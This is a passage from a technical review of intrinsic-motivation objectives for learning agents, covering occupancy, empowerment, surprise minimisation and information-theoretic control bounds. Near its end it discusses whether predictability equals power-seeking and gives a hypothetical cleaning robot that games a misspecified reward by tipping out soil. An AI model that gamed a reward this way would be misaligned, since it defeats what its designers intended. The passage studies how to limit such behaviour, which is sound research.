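The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less than earlier ones. The paper proves that this is the only measure that meets a few conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the value of a path is the sum of the values of its parts.

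Path entropy differs from the entropy of state visits (state entropy). An agent that walks round four rooms in a fixed order, spending equal time in each, has a state entropy of 2 bits. Its path entropy is 0 because every step is certain in advance. An agent that maximises state entropy could follow this route for ever, but an occupancy agent would have to vary it.

Path entropy also differs from empowerment because it counts actions even if they have no effect. Suppose each of the three lamp rooms has two buttons, and only those in the switch room work. If β is 0, an agent that presses buttons at random earns 1 bit per press in every room. If α and β are both 1, it earns 2 bits per press in the flicker room and 1 in the others. Kiefer notes that a negative β makes the principle approximate empowerment, since the agent then loses reward for noise. But with α at 1 and β at −1, the agent still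 earns 1 bit in the unlit room for pressing buttons that do nothing, so the approximation works only where different actions have different results.

The maximum occupancy principle has no explicit reward for staying alive, yet occupancy agents look for food. In simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a dead agent can only stay where it is, so all its future steps have zero entropy. A living agent with five equally likely actions gains 2.32 bits per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this adds up to about 232 bits over an unlimited future. An agent that walks straight to food for three steps, with no variety in its actions, gives up only about 7 of those bits. The team describes this as a survival instinct implicit in the principle.

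One test, with β set to 0, used a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agents used energy as they moved. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms and went almost directly to food when its energy was low. A comparison agent was rewarded for food and took enough random actions to live about as long as the occupancy agent. It spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved entirely at random died before seeing much of the grid.

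In another test, one room moved the agent to random neighbouring cells whatever action it took. Depending on the discount factor, occupancy agents with a positive β were either drawn to this room or avoided it. The room could attract them because noise counts as variety when β is positive, but they also had to be able to reach food to live long.

### Where does the survival instinct come from?

Kiefer objects that the principle only appears to derive survival from entropy. Treating death as a state of zero entropy is plausible in a toy world, but in a physical one a dead body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. An agent that maximised entropy without restriction should therefore favour death. Occupancy agents avoid it because their designer has separated the agent's actions from the environment's states and decided that a dead agent has no choice of action.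 Kiefer argues that this division is a hidden constraint that serves the same function as the explicit preferences in active inference.

The objection is strongest when β is positive, because the disorder of a decaying body could then count as variety in states. It is weaker when β is 0, as in most of the experiments, because then only variety in actions counts and a dead agent takes none. But Kiefer's main point still applies, since the agent can lose its actions only if the designer has specified which actions belong to it. The principle explains why an agent with a limited life would look after itself, given a definition of that life, but not where the definition comes from.

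Empowerment depends on a similar decision, because death removes an agent's influence only if the designer gives all its actions after death the same effect. In active inference, the designer assigns death a low probability in the agent's preferences. All these methods can produce agents that avoid death, but each relies on an assumption about how death affects the agent's score.

Kiefer also questions the evidence that occupancy agents behave more variably than the others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that empowerment and active inference tend to produce agents whose behaviour varies little. But the agents in those experiments could see the whole state, so the ambiguity term in active inference had no effect.

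### Two food sources

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the three objectives in a world with hidden states, a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step the agent stays still or moves one cell, and either way it loses one unit of energy. Eating adds 15 units, up to a maximum of 30, and the agent dies if it runs out of energy. At every step a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only when it stands on it. Elsewhere, it observes the source as full or empty with equal probability, regardless of the source's actual state.

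All the agents kept track of how likely each source was to be full, with beliefs rounded to steps of 0.1. They used these beliefs in different ways:

- The occupancy agent maximised the entropy of its actions, with β at 0 and γ at 0.99.
- The active inference agent also used a γ of 0.99. Its preferences were equal for all combinations of position and energy, except for a low preference for having no energy. A setting called d determined how strictly it kept to the best-scoring action.
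- The empowerment agent maximised its empowerment over the next five actions.

In the main comparison, which averaged 100 episodes, the occupancy agent moved often between the two sources. The active inference and empowerment agents each settled near one source.

The result for active inference depends on d. The main comparison used a high value, which makes the agent's choices almost deterministic. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied d, running 300 episodes for each value, agents with a d of 1 or less visited both sources in 80% to 85% of episodes. At 2.5, agents visited the second source in only 5% of episodes. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 increased average survival from 539 to 4,883 steps but reduced the entropy of the agent's positions from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. (An even spread over all 25 cells would give 3.2 nats.) No tested value of d let an active inference agent both explore widely and survive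 for long.

The fairest comparison is at a d of 0.8, where the active inference agent lived about as long as the occupancy agent and varied its actions about as much.

| Measure | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

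Both agents varied their actions to a similar degree, but the active inference agent did so mostly near food. This is good evidence that the two objectives differ in more than how randomly they make the agents act. Both agents also behaved more predictably as their energy ran low.

The design of the grid explains part of the difference. Food and reliable observations are in the same places, so risk and ambiguity both favour standing on a food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more broadly in a world with many things to find out in different places. They also chose a moderate penalty for death. The penalty consistent with the agent's stated preferences is almost fourteen times as large, and with it the agent lived longer and explored less.

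The paper says that the occupancy agent has no parameter to tune, but this is true only in that it has no equivalent of d. The designers still set β and γ, and the earlier noisy-room test showed that these can change where an agent goes. Moreno-Bote also helped propose the maximum occupancy principle, so a comparison by another team would be valuable.

A second version of the grid was meant to show what happens when visits use up the food. But the listed settings give a full food source the same 20% chance of emptying whether or not the agent is standing on it, so the two versions are identical under the paper's formulas.

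The evidence about empowerment is weaker. The food sources are eight moves apart, and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so at one source it could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose this horizon to limit computation. The other two agents could plan over roughly 100 steps. The empowerment agent may have stayed at one source because of its objective, but its short horizon alone would explain the result.

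## Does making the world predictable require controlling it?

In the three lamp rooms, an agent could reduce its surprise to zero by choosing a room where nothing disturbed the lamp, without touching a switch. Many worlds keep changing regardless of what the agent does. Even in these worlds, an agent can lower its surprise in several ways, mostly without changing the world itself. It has to regulate its surroundings only when those other ways fail.

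### Four ways to be less surprised

Suppose an agent lives in a house with a lamp that keeps going on and off. It can lower its surprise in four ways:

- It can avoid the lamp, by leaving the room or facing the wall.
- It can learn to predict the lamp, if the changes follow a pattern.
- It can stop the lamp changing, for example by unplugging it.
- It can simplify its own behaviour. If the agent paces between rooms, its view changes even when the house doesn't, and standing still makes the view steadier.

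Only unplugging the lamp regulates the outside world, and trained surprise minimisers have found other ways to avoid surprise. In *TwoRoom*, the surprise minimiser often hid in the dark room, while the IC2 agent locked the particles. In Hugessen and colleagues' maze, the surprise minimiser stood still.

These routes affect different parts of the agent's surprise. Simplifying its behaviour reduces the variety caused by its own actions. Avoiding the lamp and unplugging it both reduce the noise that reaches the agent, so they get the same score if it is based only on what the agent sees. Learning brings the agent's model closer to what really happens, without changing the lamp or the view.

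### A lamp that keeps flipping

Suppose the lamp has a 10% chance of flipping at every tick. In the long run it is on half the time, so its visitation entropy is 1 bit. But an agent that knows the lamp's current state can be 90% sure of the next one, so the next state carries only 0.47 bits. A model that only records how often the lamp is on, as SMiRL's does, has an average surprise of 1 bit per tick. A model that has learned the lamp's chance of flipping can use the current state to reduce this to 0.47 bits, the minimum for any model.

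If the agent has a switch, it sees the lamp after each possible flip and can turn it off before the program records its state. If it always does so, the record shows "off" every time, and both quantities fall to zero. The table also shows what happens if the agent can act only after the program records the state.

| What the agent does | Visitation entropy | Uncertainty about the next state |
|---|---|---|
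| Watches the lamp | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Turns it off before each record | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Turns it off after each record | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

The slow agent always starts a tick with the lamp off, but the record shows the lamp on in one tick out of ten. If the agent's reward depends on visitation entropy, it still gains 0.53 bits per tick. If the reward depends on how well the agent forecasts the next state, it gains nothing, because knowing that the lamp is off makes the next state no easier to forecast than knowing that it is on.

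In the undisturbed switch room, a surprise minimiser had no use for the switch and did just as well in the unlit room. Here the disturbance makes the same switch useful, because using it can reduce surprise by up to 1 bit per tick.

### When only regulation works

The switch is valuable only if the agent can't get the same reward more easily. Six conditions together rule out the alternatives.

The disturbance has to be inescapable. If the next room has a steady lamp, the agent can move there, as the agents in *HauntedHouse* moved to the safe room. The disturbance also has to come from outside the agent, since otherwise the agent could remove it by standing still.

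The score has to cover what is out of view. An agent that faces the wall has no surprise about what it sees. If the score depends on its beliefs, its uncertainty about the lamp grows until "on" and "off" seem equally likely, and under the niche-creation reward this costs 1 bit per tick. (IC2's formula is more lenient, because it doesn't penalise a vague belief that has settled.)

An agent has a reason to interfere only if the lamp remains partly unpredictable after learning. If the lamp flipped every tenth tick, an agent whose model counted ticks could forecast it perfectly and would have no reason to interfere. An agent whose model recorded only how often the lamp was on would still have a surprise of 1 bit per tick. A cruder model can therefore give an agent more reason to regulate its world.

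The agent's horizon has to be long enough for using the switch to reduce total surprise. Suppose the agent must go down an unfamiliar corridor to reach the switch, which adds 5 bits of surprise. If the switch then reduces surprise by 0.47 bits per tick, it takes 11 ticks to offset the added surprise, or five ticks if the reduction is 1 bit per tick.

Finally, the agent's actions have to be able to stop the change, though they don't have to work every time. If the agent always tries to turn the lamp off but the switch fails to respond one time in ten, visitation entropy still falls from 1 bit to about 0.09. If the switch does nothing, the agent can't lower the entropy, however strongly it is motivated to.

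When all six conditions hold, an agent can reach its lowest surprise only through regulation. It needs enough influence over whatever is varying to cancel the disturbance, but no more. A switch that could also turn the lamp any of sixteen colours would give the agent more influence without making the lamp more predictable. The conditions describe only the best policy, which an agent may fail to learn.

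### How much a regulator has to know

A regulator often has to look before it acts. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on how much looking can help. They compared controllers that act without observing the system, which engineers call open-loop, with controllers that observe it first and use feedback. Their bound is

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without looking + information the controller has about the state

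The information is the mutual information between the controller and the system just before the controller acts. Each bit lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a two-state system and a controller that can either keep the present state or flip it. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off is one example. Without measuring the lamp's state, the controller can't make it more predictable, because keeping and flipping both leave the lamp on half the time. If the controller measures the state first, it gains 1 bit of information and can remove the lamp's entire 1 bit of entropy by flipping it only when it is on.

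*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, adds an unreliable sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information. A controller that follows it leaves the lamp on one time in ten, so 0.47 bits of entropy remain and the controller has removed 0.53, the most the bound allows. But information doesn't always help. Suppose the lamp was on only 10% of the time to begin with. The same sensor then supplies 0.21 bits, but a controller that can only keep or flip the lamp's state can't use that information to make the lamp more predictable. When the sensor reads "on", the lamp is off half the time, so flipping it is no better than leaving it.

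The bound also applies to the disturbed lamp. Each tick adds 0.47 bits of entropy to a lamp that was off, so an agent that can only keep or flip the lamp's state must take in at least 0.47 bits per tick to make sure it stays off. One look at the lamp supplies exactly this amount. An agent with an "off" button that worked in either state could press it every tick without looking. How much information a regulator needs therefore depends on which actions it has as well as on the disturbance.

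The later paper also clarifies how to calculate the part of the bound for acting without looking. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups, which is 2 bits of entropy. One action tips the first two cups into a bowl, and another tips the last two into the same bowl. A controller that doesn't look can remove only 0.5 bits, since half the time the marble stays in one of the other cups. A controller that learns which pair holds the marble gains 1 bit of information and can tip the right pair, removing all 2 bits, which is more than 0.5 plus 1. The bound holds only if the part for acting without looking is the most that a controller could remove that way from any starting distribution, because looking changes the distribution that the controller acts on. Here that maximum is 1.58 bits, so the limit is 2.58 bits.

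A locked particle in *TwoRoom* needs no further control, but some systems become less predictable at every step, so their regulators can never stop. If the range of places where a system might be doubles at each step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the range from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a short equation whose output is chaotic. Their feedback controller made small changes to the equation whenever the output came near 0.7355, a value at which it would stay forever if there were no error. The controller ran from step 50 to step 150 and held the output near this value, but the chaos returned as soon as it stopped.

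### What a good regulator does with its influence

Empowerment measures how much information an agent could pass to the world, whereas a regulator needs information from the world. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, describe the question of how much a controller could pass to the world as complementary to that of how little it must receive to meet an objective. For the keep-or-flip lamp, the controller must receive at least 0.47 bits per tick and could pass up to 1 bit to the world.

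A perfect regulator's actions can't be inferred from the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd prove that, if every action changes entropy by the same amount, a controller makes full use of its information only when its action and the final state share no information. The agent that holds the disturbed lamp off has to vary its actions to do so, flipping the switch in about one tick out of ten. But anyone who saw only the lamp after each action would see it off every time and couldn't tell when the agent had acted. The agent's effective empowerment over the lamp is therefore zero, even though it keeps using the switch.

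The theory also distinguishes regulating a system from knowing its state, much as Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish beliefs that don't change from beliefs that are certain. Touchette and Lloyd add that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that low entropy alone is not enough. A lamp that is always on and one that is always off both have zero entropy, but only the first helps someone who wants to read.

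By the second law of thermodynamics, if an open-loop controller lowers a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. An agent that makes one part of the world more orderly therefore makes another less orderly, and whether this lowers its reward depends on which parts the reward measures.

### Does every good regulator have a model?

The title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were always true, an agent would have to learn how its world works before it could regulate it.

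*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem only for the simplest regulators among those that minimise the entropy of the outcome. Under the theorem, any such regulator is a homomorphic image of the system, which roughly means a simplified copy. The agent that flips the lamp when it is on and leaves it when it is off fits this description, because its two actions correspond to the lamp's two states.

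The theorem covers only the simplest regulators. Suppose the agent has two identical flip buttons and picks one at random whenever the lamp is on. It keeps the lamp off just as well, but the lamp's state no longer determines its action, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the agent has an "off" button, the simplest good regulator presses it at every tick. That regulator counts as a copy of the lamp only in the trivial sense that it treats the lamp's two states as the same.

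The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that the results of actions are certain. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers such assumptions very unlikely to hold in real settings and the theorem of little direct use for neural networks. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace it with a theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that see only part of the world. Their version uses a weaker idea of a model.

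Virgo and colleagues start from a set of acceptable situations, each of which pairs a state of the agent with a state of the world. An agent is a good regulator if there is some group of these pairs that the system never leaves once it starts there. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the world is in one of the states paired with it in the group. For example, suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees and heats only when the room is below 22. When the thermostat is heating, an observer can say it "believes" the room is between 19 and 22 degrees.

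Nothing can leave the group, so these attributed beliefs never become false. They also change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would given the same sensor readings, except that the reasoner may forget details. The proof shows that such a group exists if and only if consistent beliefs of this kind exist.

Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which regulates a door's position very well but has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a model in a much richer sense. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues' proof covers only deterministic systems, and they say that the extension to random ones isn't obvious.

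According to both theorems, an agent that regulates has some kind of model. They don't imply that an agent that predicts also regulates. For example, an agent can have an excellent model of the weather without regulating anything.

### Using a change in entropy as a sign of control

If regulation lowers entropy, a designer might try to detect control by measuring how far an agent moves entropy from where it would otherwise be. Hugessen and colleagues built their surprise-adaptive agent on this idea. SMiRL's entropy gap compares several trained agents to find out whether an environment suits surprise minimisation, while the surprise-adaptive agent makes the choice during its own training:

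1. An agent that acts at random plays the game, and the program measures the entropy of the states it visits.
2. At the start of each episode, the program decides whether to reward the agent for lowering surprise or for raising it.
3. The agent trains for one episode on that reward.
4. The program calculates feedback on its decision and uses it to make the next one.

The feedback is

feedback = |entropy of this episode − random agent's entropy| ÷ random agent's entropy

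The program chooses with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options whose outcomes are unknown. It usually picks the option with the better average feedback, but gives a bonus to one it has rarely tried. The feedback depends only on the size of the change in entropy, so a 40% rise counts as much as a 40% fall. Hugessen and colleagues reason that a random agent can't control entropy because it never responds to what it observes, so an agent whose entropy differs a lot from the random agent's must be controlling it.

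They trained the agent with five random seeds and 10 million steps per game. In the games they had designed or chosen to illustrate the method, it settled on these objectives:

| Game | Objective | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Raise surprise | Found the goal |
| Tetris | Lower surprise | Survived to the end of the episode |
| *Butterflies*, large map | Lower surprise | Caught more than half of the butterflies |
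| *Butterflies*, small map | Raise surprise | Avoided the butterflies |

The butterfly results show how much the feedback depends on the random agent. On the small map, random movement already catches most of the butterflies, so catching them changes entropy no more than avoiding them does. When the team varied the number of butterflies on the large map, the agent avoided them if there were very many, caught almost all of them if there were very few, and kept switching between the two objectives at intermediate numbers. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the agent earned high task rewards in all of these games, which is hard to reconcile with the small map, where the task was to catch butterflies.

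Results were mixed in games that the team had not selected for their entropy. In the Atari version of *Freeway*, the adaptive agent did slightly better than one that only raised surprise, and an agent trained on the real reward did best. In the simplified version of *Freeway*, the adaptive agent matched an agent trained on the real reward, and in simplified *Breakout* it did about as well as one. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, changing entropy had little to do with playing well.

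The method is a practical way to choose between two objectives, but a change in entropy is an unreliable sign of control. An agent that stands still in a maze has much lower entropy than one that wanders, but it has only simplified its own behaviour. The measure can also fail to detect control. Suppose an agent in the switch room uses the lamp to send messages, with "on" and "off" equally common. The lamp's entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the agent had pressed the switch at random, so the feedback is zero even though the agent determines every state of the lamp.

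The feedback is also lopsided when it measures entropy in bits, as for a lamp or a grid of cells. That entropy cannot be negative, so it can fall by at most 100% but rise by much more. If a random agent has an entropy of 1 bit in a world that allows up to 4, perfect regulation produces feedback of 1, while a policy that spreads out as much as possible produces 3.

### Creating surprises that another policy must undo

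*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) trains two competing policies, one to raise surprise and one to lower it, which take turns moving the same body. The Control policy earns more reward for observations that are more probable under a model of the current episode, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of what Control earns on Control's next turn. Only the second half of Control's turn counts, so that Control can pass through unfamiliar states to reach more predictable ones.

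Explore gains nothing from noise that Control can quickly escape. It does best by leaving the body where it is hard to recover, and Control then has to learn how to recover.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this competition can lead to broad exploration. They assume that each observation reveals the state that produced it, though one state may produce many different observations. It follows that

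entropy of observations = entropy of states + average noise in the observations

An agent that maximises the entropy of its observations will therefore favour noisy places. If one room has 10 bits more noise than another and the agent can divide its time freely, it will spend 1,024 times as long in the noisy one. An agent that minimises the same entropy will settle in the quietest state. But if Control can get from any state to a quiet one by the end of its turn, noise doesn't affect the outcome, and Explore can raise the entropy only by making Control finish in many different quiet states. Every state is then within one turn of a state the agent visits.

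This theorem covers worlds where the agent can always escape the disturbance. Control reduces its surprise by going somewhere quiet, and the proof doesn't require it to make a noisy place quieter. Experiments are needed to show whether the competition teaches regulation.

The main test used grids of four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random. The agent could see only the area around it. Agents trained with Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms over the course of training, and more rooms per episode than agents trained with the other methods. The lights distracted the RND agents, and the SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. Adversarial Surprise also scored highest in three of four Atari games and in a Doom game. However, the team trained each method with six seeds and plotted only the best three, so the plots show how each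 method performs when training goes well but not how often that happens.

Two smaller tests bear more directly on regulation. In one, a door separated a room of flashing lights from an empty one. The agent began among the lights, and Control had the first and last of three turns. Training went through these stages:

1. Control learned to find the door and go to the empty room.
2. Explore learned to go back and move as far from the door as it could, so that Control couldn't return in time.
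3. Control learned to shut the door on its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get back to the lights.

At first Control only had to avoid the lights. Once Explore had made avoidance unreliable, Control began to regulate the door, which fits the condition that the disturbance has to be inescapable. Control secured its hiding place, but the lights kept flashing in the other room.

The other test included a switch that stopped the lights. Agents trained with SMiRL learned to press it about as often as those trained with Adversarial Surprise, while RND agents never did. An agent therefore doesn't need a rival policy to regulate its environment if it has an action that removes the disturbance directly. Adversarial Surprise outperformed SMiRL only when Fickinger and colleagues cleared the record of past observations after each pair of turns. They suggest that a long record rewards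 the agent for returning to familiar places, while a short one gives it more reason to reduce the disorder at once.

### Is predictability the same as power?

A bolder view, raised in discussions of AI safety, is that seeking power and minimising free energy in the environment are the same thing. If so, one could measure an AI system's power-seeking by how much it reduces the unpredictability of its surroundings.

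Alice and Bob are playing chess. Alice controls her own moves, which on this view means that she can predict them almost perfectly. Bob's moves belong to her environment, because she can't predict them. If his behaviour depends on n yes-or-no facts that she doesn't know, the game could go in 2ⁿ different ways. This uncertainty makes it useful for Alice to keep her options open, whereas a player who can force checkmate in eight moves doesn't need to. Each fact that Alice learns about Bob halves the number of possible futures. If she could read his mind, no uncertainty would remain, and she would have as much power as the game allows. The shares of the future determined by Alice and by her environment add up to one, so when the environment's share falls, hers must rise.

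The argument is partly right. Information helps an agent regulate when it can respond to what it learns, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits how much the information can help. The disturbed lamp also shows that influence can make the world more predictable. But the argument needs much more support than this, because it treats predictability and control as identical.

A solar eclipse is a counterexample. Astronomers can forecast one years ahead, so it hardly surprises them, but they cannot bring it forward, delay it or prevent it. By the argument's definition, they would count as controlling the moon's path. The same problem arises in chess. If Bob can force checkmate in three moves, Alice will lose even if she can predict every move he makes.

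An agent can also gain influence without any gain in predictability. Suppose someone connects a working switch to the lamp in the unlit room, and the agent there never touches it. The agent's influence rises from 0 to 1 bit, while its surprise stays at zero.

In the equation from the lamp rooms, the total variety of outcomes is the variety due to the agent's actions plus the variety due to noise. The mistake is to assume that this total is fixed. Repairing the faulty switch replaces variety due to noise with variety due to the agent's actions, as the argument implies, but removing the bulb reduces both to zero. Reducing noise increases the agent's influence only if the total does not fall, or falls by less than the noise does. An agent rewarded for predictability has no reason to prevent the total from falling.

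Power can still be valuable to an agent that knows everything about how its world works, because the agent may not know which goal it will have tomorrow. The argument's further claim, that power has no value once nothing is uncertain, is true of a player with one fixed goal and a known way to reach it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures power by averaging over many possible goals, and by that measure states still differ greatly in power even when the agent can predict its world perfectly.

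## When does a reward for predictability make an agent cautious?

A reward for predictability makes an agent cautious in a useful way only if familiar conditions are safe and harmful ones look unfamiliar. Such an agent loses reward whenever it leaves familiar conditions, which gives it a reason to avoid risky novelties. But unlike a thermostat, which keeps to a temperature someone has chosen, a surprise minimiser learns which conditions to maintain from whatever happens to it, so it may learn to maintain harmful ones.

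### A set point learned from experience

When SMiRL fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to continuous readings, the surprise of a reading s, leaving out a constant, is log σ + (s − μ)² / 2σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past readings. The squared term is zero at the mean and quadruples when the deviation doubles, so the mean works like a thermostat's set point. The penalty for a given deviation is larger when σ is smaller. A deviation of 1 adds 0.5 nats if σ is 1, and 2 nats if σ is 0.5. As the agent settles, its readings vary less, so σ shrinks and the penalty for the same deviation grows.

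The set point also becomes harder to move as readings accumulate, because it is the average of all of them. A reading of 22 degrees raises the average by 0.2 degrees after 9 readings of 20, but by only 0.02 after 99. Early in an episode, a few similar readings can make the penalty for a different one very large. If the first two readings are 20.0 and 20.2 degrees, their standard deviation is 0.1, and a third reading of 21 incurs a penalty of about 40 nats.

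In active inference, by contrast, the set point is normally a fixed, built-in preference. Suppose two agents start in a house at 12 degrees. One has a fixed preference for 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so each reading of 12 carries 32 nats more surprise than a reading of 20, which gives it a strong reason to turn on the heating. The other learns that 12 degrees is normal and has no such reason. If the heating is permanently broken, however, the first agent's surprise stays high, while the second agent's falls as it adapts.

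### Adding familiarity to a task reward

Designers can use surprise minimisation to influence how an agent carries out a task:

total reward = task reward + α × SMiRL reward

Berseth and colleagues chose the weight α so that the two terms had similar sizes. They expected the combination to help on tasks where doing well means avoiding unpredictable events such as falls, because the SMiRL reward gives the agent feedback at every step.

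They tested this in *Walk*, where the simulated humanoid learns to walk, and in *DefendTheLine*, where the task reward was based on survival time. Over 12 seeds, the SMiRL term sped up learning substantially and reduced falls and deaths. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact figures. In the easier *TakeCover* and Tetris, the SMiRL term also sped up learning, while novelty bonuses generally made performance much worse.

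In another version of *Walk*, the agent's record started with eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long, which total just over a minute at the robot's control rate of 30 steps per second. The agent learned faster still and fell less often. This is a basic form of imitation that needs no record of which actions the walker took. The model does not represent the order of states, so the recordings show the agent which poses are normal, and the agent has to learn to move forward from the task reward. The recordings also make the set point almost fixed, because after 256 steps the agent's own experience makes up only 11% of its record.

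*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to electricity pricing in a simulated office. Each day, a controller receives the grid's prices and sets prices for the workers, who shift their energy use in response. The controller's task is to lower the total cost, and its SMiRL term rewards it when energy use at each hour resembles use at the same hour on earlier days.

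The best weight for the SMiRL term was about 0.12. At that weight, the controller reached its final performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for a controller without the term, and the final task reward was the same. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than one without the term, perhaps because it explored too little. Each step is a day, so even 50,000 steps would take 137 years in a real office. The plots show variation within blocks of 100 steps but not between training runs, so they don't show how reliable the speed-up is.

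The faster controller also led the workers to use most of their energy just before the expensive hours. This lowers the building's bill, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They reasonably attribute the problem to the task reward, which ignores the grid. But the SMiRL term did not prevent it either, because a peak that occurs at the same time every day is not surprising.

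### Agents that are easy to predict

Other researchers penalise behaviour that is hard to predict or that depends on a lot of information. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge an agent for each bit it takes from its observations, with a refund for whatever it could already predict:

reward = task reward − λ × (bits used − bits predicted)

Here λ is the penalty per bit. Suppose a driver needs to know whether the car ahead is braking. If there is a 50% chance that it is, finding out takes 1 bit. If the driver can predict with 90% confidence that the car won't brake, finding out takes 0.47 bits on average. The agent can therefore use fewer bits by learning to predict better or by staying in situations that need less attention.

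In a simulated driving task that rewarded driving fast without colliding, agents with a tighter limit on information overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking, they left a longer gap to the car ahead. The agents used more bits of information when another car was within 15 metres, and those with a tight limit avoided this extra use by staying more than 30 metres behind.

These agents also coped better with faults. A simulated four-legged robot that used few bits stayed upright when an adversary disturbed its movements, while robots that used 3 bits or more flipped over. Robots that used fewer bits also did better when the team made their bodies heavier or the ground more slippery. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if a policy uses at most C nats of information per episode, acting without looking reduces its expected return by at most

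largest possible return × √(C/2)

At 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 10% of the largest possible return, but at 2 nats or more the limit is too loose to be informative. The main disadvantage is that agents that use little information often earn less on the task they train for. The team thinks this is probably unavoidable.

In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) penalise the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state given the earlier ones. Unlike SMiRL, this method doesn't penalise regular change. For example, a lamp that alternates between on and off at every tick has an entropy rate of zero.

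In practice, they train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and penalise the agent where the model's errors are large. This measure leaves out randomness in the agent's own choices, so in a deterministic world it would be the same for every policy. However, they prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this measure also minimises the true entropy rate.

The team's driving experiments show why a predictable agent need not be cautious. On a simulated highway, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. With a medium penalty, average speed was 10% lower than for a standard agent, episodes lasted 21% longer and total reward was 11% higher, although reward per step fell. At a roundabout, agents with the penalty drove through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and they gained by leaving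 it quickly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't claim that lowering the entropy rate is desirable in every application.

Later papers also distinguish between simplicity, stability and predictability. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Young and Pugeault that penalises an agent if small differences in its starting state quickly grow into large ones. The 2025 paper instead argues for stable, less random exploration and does not aim for predictable dynamics.

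*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the mutual information between an agent's state and its action. Over 50 seeds in two environments, simpler policies earned less reward, and their results varied more between seeds. A policy that ignores the agent's state is as simple as possible by this measure, but it may choose actions at random, so an agent with a simple policy can be hard to predict.

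### Limiting the harm of a misspecified reward

Berseth and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that surprise minimisation might reduce the harm from a misspecified reward, one that fails to capture what its designer wanted. Unusual behaviour probably departs from the designer's intentions, so penalising it might keep the agent closer to them.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for the dirt it collects and discovers that it can tip soil out of plant pots and vacuum it up. If its record contains 100 states from ordinary cleaning and the model starts every count at one, the first state with soil on the floor brings a penalty of 4.6 nats. This may be enough to deter the robot, depending on the weight of the SMiRL term and the reward for the soil. If the robot continues anyway, the penalty for another such state falls to 1.1 nats after 50 of them. The penalty has no effect if the robot's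 sensors don't register the soil, or if its record already includes tipped pots.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation for the same problem. This method instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of test goals, which can be random reward functions. For each goal, the agent estimates its attainable reward, the most it could expect to earn if it pursued that goal from then on.

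penalty = sum over test goals of |attainable reward after the action − attainable reward after doing nothing|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ total attainable reward after doing nothing

Suppose there are three test goals, and an agent that does nothing could still earn 10 from each. If breaking a machine would reduce one of these to 4, the penalty is 6. Dividing by the total of 30 gives 0.2, and multiplying by the paper's default λ of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.13. The agent is penalised for breaking the machine even though none of the test goals has to match what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues expect this to work because damage tends to affect many goals at once. In a grid where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, as few as five random goals were enough to stop it from doing so.

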